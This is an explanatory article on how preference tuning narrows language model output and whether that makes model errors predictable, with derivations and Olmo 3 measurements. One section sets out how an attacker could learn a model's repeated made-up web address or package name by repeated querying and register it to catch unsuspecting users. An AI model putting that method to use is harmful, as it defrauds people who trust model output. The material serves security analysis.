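# Whether reduced output diversity from preference tuning makes language model errors more predictable and exploitable

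## What do preference tuning, output diversity and a predictable error mean?

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. It usually makes answers more useful, but it often also makes them more alike, so that many people who ask the same question get much the same reply. When that reply is wrong, the sameness raises a security question, because someone who knows in advance which mistake a model will make can prepare for it. This is a concern only if preference tuning reduces variety, the reduced variety shows up as repeated errors, and an attacker can benefit from them. If models from different developers also share their errors, the same preparation can be used against more people.

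### From a prompt to an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A neural network uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A model therefore assigns some probability to every possible answer instead of storing a single one, and each run draws one of them.

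*Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes temperature as the number controlling how sharp the distribution is. Changing it affects how tokens are sampled but leaves the model unchanged. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those values at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, which is known as greedy decoding.

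Raising the temperature is often a disappointing way to add variety, for reasons that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) explains. Softmax gives every token some probability, including the thousands that would make no sense at that point in the sentence, and a higher temperature makes those more likely along with the sensible alternatives. In the simplified case that the paper analyses, the share of good answers that the model can produce typically grows at first, peaks, and then falls below where it started. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example from a preference-tuned model that was asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. Both of the samples it prints feature a Dr. Amelia and her father. When the temperature was raised to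 1.4, both stories had a sibling instead of the father, but only one had a new name for the doctor. The other still featured a Dr. Amelia, and it broke down into non-words and scraps of code.

Users cannot change the temperature on some current models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature a user sends, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models.

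### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant, and it has three main methods.

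Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model sees example prompts with example answers and learns to imitate the answers token by token. People wrote most of the early examples, but today other models often write them. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is a form of distillation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that developers fine-tuned one version of Olmo 3, a model family with openly published weights and training data, on about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two teacher models. A narrow set of teachers could reduce variety before preference tuning begins, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant cannot by itself show that preference tuning caused a loss of variety.

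Preference tuning works on whole answers, and it also shows the model what to avoid. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or other models compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer y a score r(y) such that the probability of a judge preferring y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model then generates answers, and training adjusts it to maximise

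average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model).

The reference model is the model from which preference tuning started, normally the one produced by SFT. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the tuned model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned probability to the reference probability. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the tuned model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the reference model. The KL penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and training to maximise its score without limit ends up exploiting its errors. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model.

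Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. For each pair with a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, training maximises

log σ( β × [ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) ] ),

where π is the probability under the tuned model and π_ref the probability under the reference model. In words, the preferred answer should gain more probability, relative to where it began, than the rejected one. The objective has the same ideal solution as RLHF, so a theoretical argument about the effect of the KL penalty on variety applies to both.

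The newest method is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, distinguishes it from preference tuning because a program scores the answers instead of a learned reward model. The program might be a unit test for code or an exact comparison with the known answer. Like preference tuning, this method rewards some answers over others and can concentrate probability, but its rewards don't depend on human preferences.

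The emphasis on each stage has shifted over time. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT and 31,000 prompts for the final RLHF step. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Lambert writes that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models for different fields and then distilling them into one. Some models skip stages, such as the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and are therefore a useful comparison.

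### How to measure variety

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from run to run. The difference can lie in the wording or in the meaning, and a measure of one may miss the other entirely. Consider two invented sets of answers to the question of what the capital of Australia is. (It is Canberra.)

- Set A: "Sydney is the capital of Australia." "Australia's capital city is Sydney." "The Australian capital is called Sydney." "That would be Sydney."
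- Set B: "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The same sentence with Canberra, with Melbourne and with Perth.

The oldest measures of diversity count distinct word sequences, or n-grams. In set A, all 17 pairs of neighbouring words are distinct, a share of 1. In set B, 8 of the 20 pairs are distinct, a share of 0.4. By this measure set A is much more varied than set B, although all four sentences in set A make the same mistake.

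Measures based on meaning rank the two sets in the opposite order. One approach puts two answers in the same semantic cluster when each implies the other, then counts the clusters. Set A has one and set B has four. Another approach averages the distance between sentence embeddings over all pairs of answers. These embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together.

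The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed from ecology, turns similarities into an effective number of different answers. It rests on Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

in bits. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and 2² = 4 recovers their number. When the outcomes are unequal, 2 to the power H gives the number of equally likely outcomes that would be just as uncertain. To apply this to text, one fills a table with the similarity of every answer to every other, from 0 to 1, divides it by the number of answers, and computes the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, which are non-negative and add up to one. With completely distinct answers the eigenvalues reduce to the shares of each answer. A sample with 90 copies of one answer and 10 of another then scores about 1.4, well short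 of 2, since the second answer is rare.

| Measure | Set A (one meaning) | Set B (four meanings) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct word pairs | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Semantic clusters | 1 | 4 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0 | 1 |
| Vendi score | 1 | 4 |

The last two rows use an idealized similarity of 1 for the same city and 0 for different cities. A real embedding model would probably place the sentences in set B close together because they differ by one word, and would therefore understate a difference that matters a lot to the person asking. Clusters are the safer measure for short factual answers.

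The pattern of set A also occurs in practice. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from each Olmo 3 model. On story-writing prompts, a fully post-trained model used a richer vocabulary than the base model but wrote stories that were more alike. The length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the post-trained one, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Vendi scores also fell, but they use the same embeddings as the mean distance, so they add little independent support.

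The choice of embedding measure also matters. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 measures on data with controlled diversity, separately varying the number of categories, how evenly the data was spread across them, and the distance between them. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Evenness matters most for predicting errors, because a model with many possible wrong answers is still easy to predict if it nearly always gives the same one.

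### Two kinds of predictable error

An error can be predictable because one model repeats it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent only if the model's greedy answer and 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5 are all wrong and all mean the same thing.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) uses a graded measure called the collision index, which is the chance that two wrong answers drawn from the same model on the same question match. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers about Australia's capital: Sydney five times, Melbourne twice and Perth once. There are 8 × 7 = 56 ordered ways to pick two of them, and 5 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 22 of these match, so the index is 22/56, or about 0.39. The index describes only the wrong answers, so a model that is rarely wrong can have a high index even though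 an attacker would wait a long time for each mistake.

The other kind of predictability is across models, when two models make the same error and studying one reveals something about the other. If two models both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly and pick at random among three wrong options, they will agree a third of the time. Errors are correlated when agreement exceeds such a baseline, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this test. Some wrong options are more likely to be chosen than others, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates the expected agreement on each question from the remaining models in the comparison.

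Those two works also divide by different totals. Say one model answers Sydney three times in five and Canberra twice, while another answers Sydney twice, Melbourne once and Canberra twice. Of the 25 possible pairings of their answers, 6 have Sydney for both. Both models are wrong in 9 pairings, which gives an agreement of 6/9, or 67%. At least one is wrong in 21, which gives 6/21, or 29%. The first figure measures how alike the errors are when both models are wrong, and the second also depends on how often they are wrong together. Percentages from different studies can't be compared without knowing which total each study used.

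An error can be predictable from a model's own repeated answers without being predictable from another model's answers. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B made the same error as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B, from a different developer, made self-consistent errors.

### How well can an attacker guess?

Shannon entropy averages over all outcomes. An attacker with one attempt needs only the most likely outcome, and the matching quantity is min-entropy, the negative logarithm of the largest probability:

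H_min = −log₂ p_max.

Suppose a model does not know a small charity's web address and sometimes makes one up. When it does, it produces one of four false addresses, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The Shannon entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits, the same as for about 3.4 equally likely addresses. The best single guess is right half the time, so the min-entropy is 1 bit.

If the first address keeps its probability of 1/2 and 64 others share the remaining half equally, the Shannon entropy rises to 4 bits, the same as for 16 equally likely addresses. The min-entropy stays at 1 bit because the attacker's best guess still succeeds half the time. Average diversity can therefore rise without making a model harder to attack, so entropy or a Vendi score alone is not enough to determine how guessable the model's errors are.

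### When a predictable error becomes exploitable

Most predictable errors are of no use to an attacker. A model that always names Sydney as the capital misinforms people, but the mistake gives a criminal nothing to take over. For an error to be exploitable, three conditions have to hold together:

1. The attacker can learn the error beforehand, usually by putting the same question to the model many times.
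2. The attacker can place something where the error leads.
3. The victim acts on the output without checking it.

The charity's false address can meet all three conditions, because anyone can register an unused web address and put a fraudulent donation page there. Attackers can exploit software package names that models invent in a similar way. The second condition is simpler to meet when a model suggests the same password to many people, because the attacker only has to type in the guess.

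Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of replies contain a made-up address, half of those contain the most common one, and 30% of users who see it follow it unchecked. If these rates are independent, an attacker who registers that address reaches 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%, of the people who ask. The address appears in one reply in ten, so an attacker who asks twenty times has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. Registering the second most common address as well raises the share to 4.5%, if that address accounts for a quarter of the made-up ones. Min-entropy measures the risk from a single guess, so it understates the danger when an attacker can easily make several. If another developer's model invents the same address, its users can also land on the attacker's page without any further work by the attacker.

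## Why would training on preferences narrow what a model says?

Preference tuning balances a reward against a KL penalty. With the settings developers commonly use, the mathematically optimal balance puts nearly all the probability on one answer, even when raters are divided. Researchers have also suggested that output narrows because raters prefer familiar text and because a feedback loop in training favours answers the model already gives often.

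### The ideal result of preference tuning

Without the KL penalty, the average reward is highest when the model gives the top-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, therefore conclude that pure reward maximisation unavoidably collapses the model's distribution. With the penalty, the RLHF objective for one prompt, written out as sums over all possible answers y, is

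Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The terms in square brackets do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to maximise now equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change the first term, so the quantity is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the tuned model's probabilities equal π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) likewise describes maximising reward with a KL penalty as equivalent to matching a reward-tilted version of the reference distribution.

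Z depends on every possible answer, but it cancels out when two answers are compared:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

The reward difference is divided by β inside an exponential, so when β is small, a slight advantage in reward becomes a very large advantage in probability.

### How 60% becomes 98%

The rewards come from raters' choices, through the logistic rule already given for reward models, which is known as the Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, the best-fitting reward model makes σ(r(A) − r(B)) equal to p, which means that exp(r(A) − r(B)) = p/(1 − p). Substituting this into the ratio above gives a result that Slocum and colleagues proved for both RLHF and DPO:

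odds of A after tuning = odds of A in the reference model × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, 60% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1. The odds that a rater prefers A are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Raised to the tenth power, they become about 58 to 1, so the tuned model gives A about 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and the result depends heavily on which value in that range a developer chooses.

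| β | Share of A when 60% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% |

At a β of 0.01, B would appear about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ answers. But the reference model can still outweigh the majority. If it gave B a hundred times as often as A, the tuned model would give A only 37% of the time at a β of 0.1.

With more than two answers, the share of people who like an answer best replaces p. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gives all four answers equally often and β is 0.1, the formula gives the minimum wage a probability of more than 99.99%.

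Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to wording, writing that even if a rater has no strong preference between two synonyms, the ideal tuned model would choose one of them nearly all the time. The formula supports this only if raters lean at least slightly one way. If they split exactly 50–50, the tuned model keeps the reference model's odds, but if they split 52–48, it chooses the favoured word 69% of the time at a β of 0.1 and 99.97% of the time at 0.01.

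The same amplification can remove errors or entrench them. Raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random noise. When disagreement is noise, amplifying the majority works like a majority vote. If 60% of raters pick an answer, the model in the example gives it 98% of the time, whether or not it is correct. When the majority is wrong, the correct answer, which the model used to give on half its runs, almost disappears. The model can also lose methods of solving a problem. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use one technique and 40% use another. If only the less popular technique works, the tuned model may keep trying the one that fails.

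### Does the KL penalty cause the narrowing or limit it?

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, although the table shows that a larger penalty preserves more of it. The penalty can be split into two parts:

−β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β × entropy of π + β × average of log π_ref(y).

The KL penalty used in preference tuning is an average over the tuned model's own answers, and it has two parts. The first rewards variety, and the second rewards answers to which the reference model gives high probability. A single weight, β, controls both parts, so a developer who lowers it to let preferences override the reference model also weakens the reward for variety. Soft Preference Learning gives the two parts separate weights to avoid this.

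*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces a bias to KL regularization and calls the extreme case "preference collapse". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the same term for the case where there is no KL penalty and the model completely ignores minority preferences.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula for π* but concludes the opposite, that the penalty prevents collapse. It reasons that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. This is correct but a very weak guarantee, since it is met even by an answer that appears once in 4 × 10¹⁷ samples, which no user would ever see.

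### Raters' taste for familiar text

If raters have no preference between two answers, the formula leaves the reference model's odds between them unchanged. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that variety could still shrink among equally good answers because raters favour familiar text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. It cites psychological research in which people judged easily processed content to be more truthful and of higher quality.

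Their measure of familiarity is the log-probability that a base model assigns to the text. They treat this base model as the reference model and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (A noise term that depends only on the prompt cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

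Any positive α makes γ greater than one. Among equally useful answers, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the reference model's probabilities raised to the power γ. This works like lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. Suppose a reference model tells four equally good jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the probabilities become about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%.

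A preference for familiar answers matters for errors because raters often cannot tell which answer is correct. If they don't know whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, they could choose the more familiar one, which would be the answer the base model already gave a higher probability.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which answers have separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average familiarity to one above raised an answer's chance of getting the higher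 helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

They also checked four more preference datasets against five base models, counting how often the preferred answer was the more likely one to the model. The results ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. The lowest figures were for human judgements of summaries. In one of the other datasets, the judgements came from GPT-4 rather than people.

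These estimates must be adjusted for answer length before they give a value of γ, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Without the adjustment, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 would give a γ of 6.7, and the most common of the four jokes would rise from 40% to 87%. For answers of 200 tokens, the adjusted γ is only about 1.03. The effect can still be considerable, because the total log-probabilities of long answers differ by large amounts. In the HelpSteer pairs, one standard deviation of extra familiarity multiplied an answer's odds of winning by at least 1.42. At a β of 0.1, the formula raises this to the tenth power, so the probability of an answer that much more familiar would grow by a factor of about 33 relative to an equally useful one of the same length.

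Part of the measured bias toward predictable text may be a preference for better writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that very improbable text is often defective, so a test of preference for novelty has to hold quality constant. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and coherence, and the check on the four additional datasets did not control for quality. The same paper found that post-training made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed its preferences as a judge, which weakens the concern that tuned models used as judges pass on an even stronger preference for predictable text.

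### Collapse by design

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings, training would not produce a multimodal distribution even if it reached its ideal result exactly. The paper calls a distribution multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

Preference tuning narrows a model's output when good answers have slightly different rewards and β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model, is small. The paper describes a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that the reference model gave equally often. Unequal starting probabilities can offset a reward advantage. In one of the paper's examples, an answer with a reward of 1.0 is about 6.7 times less likely under the reference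 model than an answer with a reward of 0.75. The tuned model favours the higher-scoring answer when β is below about 0.13 and the more common answer when β is above that.

The test also fails when good answers have equal rewards but unequal starting probabilities, as often happens when a program marks answers right or wrong. The reward terms cancel, so the odds between those answers stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by one correct method 90% of the time, by another 6% of the time, and gets it wrong 4% of the time. With a small β, the ideal tuned model uses the first method about 94% of the time and the second about 6%. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because the second method stays rare. But the imbalance between the two methods existed before preference tuning, which only failed to correct it.

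GX-Chen and colleagues also show that the ideal result can be varied or concentrated under either the reverse or the forward KL divergence, depending mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Their result for equal rewards holds for both. These findings cast doubt on a popular explanation for the narrowing. Researchers often say that the usual penalty, the reverse version, makes a model seek a single peak because it averages over the tuned model's answers, and that the forward version would cover every peak because it averages over the reference model's answers.

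The usual rewards can fairly be described as "designed" to produce collapse, but the form of the objective does not force it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* constructs a reward for which the same objective exactly recovers a distribution with two peaks.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random number that was either 1 or 2. Both answers earned the full reward. With the standard method, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number across a range of β values. Most of them collapsed to 1, which was the more likely output before training. Under the formula, the two numbers should have kept their original odds, so something in the training process must have added to the collapse.

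### A feedback loop during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose such a mechanism. Expected return is the average reward over the model's own answers, so each answer's reward counts in proportion to how often the model gives it. They consider a simplified model that chooses among a fixed list of answers and improves in very small steps. The advantage a of an answer is its reward minus the current average reward. For any two answers i and j, with probabilities p, they prove that

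rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j.

Suppose a model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A and B each earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. A gains on B at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.04. A's lead therefore grows even though the two answers are equally good, and its gains increase as its lead does. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, 2023) had suggested earlier that the update rule contributes to collapse. The variant tested there avoided collapse, but it was unclear whether it would settle on a stable result.

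Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call collapse inevitable. If A and B were the only answers, both advantages would be zero and their ratio would not move. In the example, the advantages of A and B shrink as C disappears, so the drift slows. A KL penalty also changes the outcome, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it opposes the pressure to collapse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tracks the total probability of bad answers in a related case, where an unreliable program scores the answers. Without a penalty, this probability ends at zero or one. Any β above zero produces a balance somewhere in between, though it can still be very lopsided.

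To test the mechanism, Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded end points, with 35 paths to the first and 7 to the second. A policy that chose evenly among the 42 paths would reach the first end point 83% of the time. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt against others in the same group, found both end points early in training but eventually reached the first nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for entropy. The policy continued to reach both when the researchers used inverse probability scaling, their name for dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred.

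### Where the explanations agree and compete

Slocum and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and GX-Chen and colleagues all use the same formula for the ideal result of training. Slocum and colleagues apply it to divided opinions, Zhang and colleagues to a taste for familiar text, and GX-Chen and colleagues to any set of rewards. These three effects can occur together. The mechanism that Sinha and colleagues describe can operate alongside them because it concerns the path that training takes.

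The accounts make different predictions about equally good answers. If raters are evenly split and don't favour familiar answers, the formula preserves the reference model's odds. Typicality bias shifts the odds towards the more familiar answer, and the feedback loop shifts them towards the more frequent one. These are often the same answer, so the cause can't be identified just by observing that a model has settled on its most common reply, and changing the training conditions is more informative.

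| Explanation | If β is larger | If the data change | If the objective changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified majorities (Slocum and colleagues) | Majority answers gain less | Evenly divided raters leave the reference odds unchanged | A separate, larger weight on entropy preserves minority answers |
| Typicality bias (Zhang and colleagues) | γ moves closer to 1 | Raters with no taste for familiar text remove the extra sharpening | Scoring by a program that checks only correctness removes the bias |
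| Concentrated ideal result (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Unequal rewards matter less; equal rewards keep the reference odds | A more varied reference model gives a more varied result | Extra reward for rare good answers evens out the probabilities |
| Feedback loop (Sinha and colleagues) | The penalty opposes collapse more strongly | Equal rewards do not prevent drift while worse answers remain | Dividing rewards by frequency removes the loop |

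Typicality bias cannot explain the collapse in the number task or on the grid, because neither involved raters. The feedback loop does not easily explain the loss of variety under ordinary DPO. DPO does not sample new answers from the model during training, so frequent answers do not collect extra reward in the way Sinha and colleagues describe. Yet variety still falls under DPO, and in some model families it falls most at that stage. Karouzos and colleagues found that in other families the largest loss comes during SFT, which none of the four accounts covers.

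### Real training may not reach the ideal result

The formula describes a model that has learned the objective perfectly. In practice, developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and the model has to apply what it learned from some prompts to all the others. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on open-ended requests with a learned reward model. Two standard algorithms raised its average reward from 10.9 to 14.8 and 15.6, and neither came close to making it repeat a single answer. Diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell only from 0.220 to about 0.19. The average number of distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, well within the margin of error, and the variety of word sequences rose.

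Training can also overshoot the formula, as it did in the number task. One possible reason with preference data is that the raters' true split is unknown. If a pair of answers has only one judgement, the data show 100% support for the winner, even if 40% of raters would have disagreed. Training on that pair alone would push the difference between the two answers' rewards up without limit. Predictions are also less reliable for rare answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that the reward implied by DPO is poorly calibrated where the reference model assigns little probability.

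Preference tuning is therefore likely to reduce variety under common settings, but the size of the loss depends on the model and the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers to some datasets vary more than the target text they are supposed to match.

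## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training?

In the Olmo 3 models, post-training removed roughly two thirds of the variety in the meaning of answers. Most of that loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before the models were trained on any preference data. Researchers more often blame preference tuning, partly because an influential early comparison used the fine-tuned model as its baseline.

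### The first measurements

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF at a β of 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike, as measured by wording and by embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often sentences from two summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

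In initial tests on general instructions, however, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF, possibly because their measures suit short texts. They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should preserve variety according to the formula for the ideal result of training. But variety fell further, another sign that real training can end up far from that ideal.

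That experiment compared RLHF with SFT and not with the base model, so it could not detect any diversity that SFT itself had removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity in a model's token predictions and in its finished outputs at each step of the pipeline. It found that SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two kinds of diversity differently. The preference stage almost certainly can narrow a model too. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of answers fell continuously during RLHF.

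### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues could start from the base model because the developers of Olmo 3 published a copy of the model after every stage. They tested 13 copies, all with 7 billion parameters, from three lines of training:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data came from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs followed, and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
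- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model that had just finished SFT, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO and reinforcement learning followed here as well.
- **RL-Zero** models, six in all, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks ranged from summaries, code and mathematics to fiction and contested moral questions. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, for 500 prompts in most tasks, and deleted any written reasoning before measuring, so the results describe final answers only. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

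| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score, which estimates the number of effectively different answers, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models of both lines. For fiction, it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the finished Think model scored 1.3, so its 16 answers varied very little.

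The Instruct line started from a Think model that had already lost 62 points, so its 38-point loss means that its own SFT stage restored about 24. The broader data may explain this recovery, but Karouzos and colleagues point out that retraining any collapsed model could have a similar effect. The broader data also did not help on every task. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions such as a required format, the Instruct model was less varied after SFT than the Think model.

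In the Instruct line, more variety was left before DPO, which removed over a third of it. The effect differed greatly between tasks. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a short program will output, DPO cut variety by 63 points while accuracy rose only from 32.4% to 32.9%. On GSM8K, DPO raised variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37. The change in variety from a training method therefore depends largely on the task and on how much variety earlier stages have left.

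The high figure for RL-Zero should also be read with caution, because most of these models had changed little in other ways. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. However, one version that trained for longer on code improved from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Its programs stayed about as varied overall as the base model's, but its correct programs were more similar to one another.

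Sampling settings explain little of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The lower setting reduced the base model's variety by 11% on average, much less than the 62% lost at one training stage.

### More ways to say the same thing

As with the stories, whose vocabulary grew richer while their plots converged, answers to PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics, became more varied in wording but more alike in content. The length-adjusted count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in the finished Think model, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09. A user who compared two answers would see different sentences and might not notice that the content had converged. On GSM8K, however, both wording and content became more uniform.

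Embeddings can also make answers look more alike than they are. Karouzos and colleagues measured contradiction with a score that exceeds 1 when pairs of answers contradict each other more than they agree. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's answers often contradicted each other even though they were close together in embedding space. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected a real range of positions or incoherence.

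### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones?

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, since there are usually many ways to be wrong. To separate this welcome loss of variety from other losses, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If only the first distance falls, the lost variety consisted of errors. If both fall, the model has also lost different ways of being right.

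On IFEval, 83% of the fall in variety was also present among correct answers, but on HumanEval the share was a tenth or less. The mean distance between HumanEval programs fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the finished Instruct model, while the distance between correct programs fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. Nearly all the lost variety came from incorrect programs that the model no longer wrote. The comparison of correct programs has a weakness, because it includes only problems with at least two correct answers, and the few HumanEval problems the base model solved were probably easy ones with an obvious solution.

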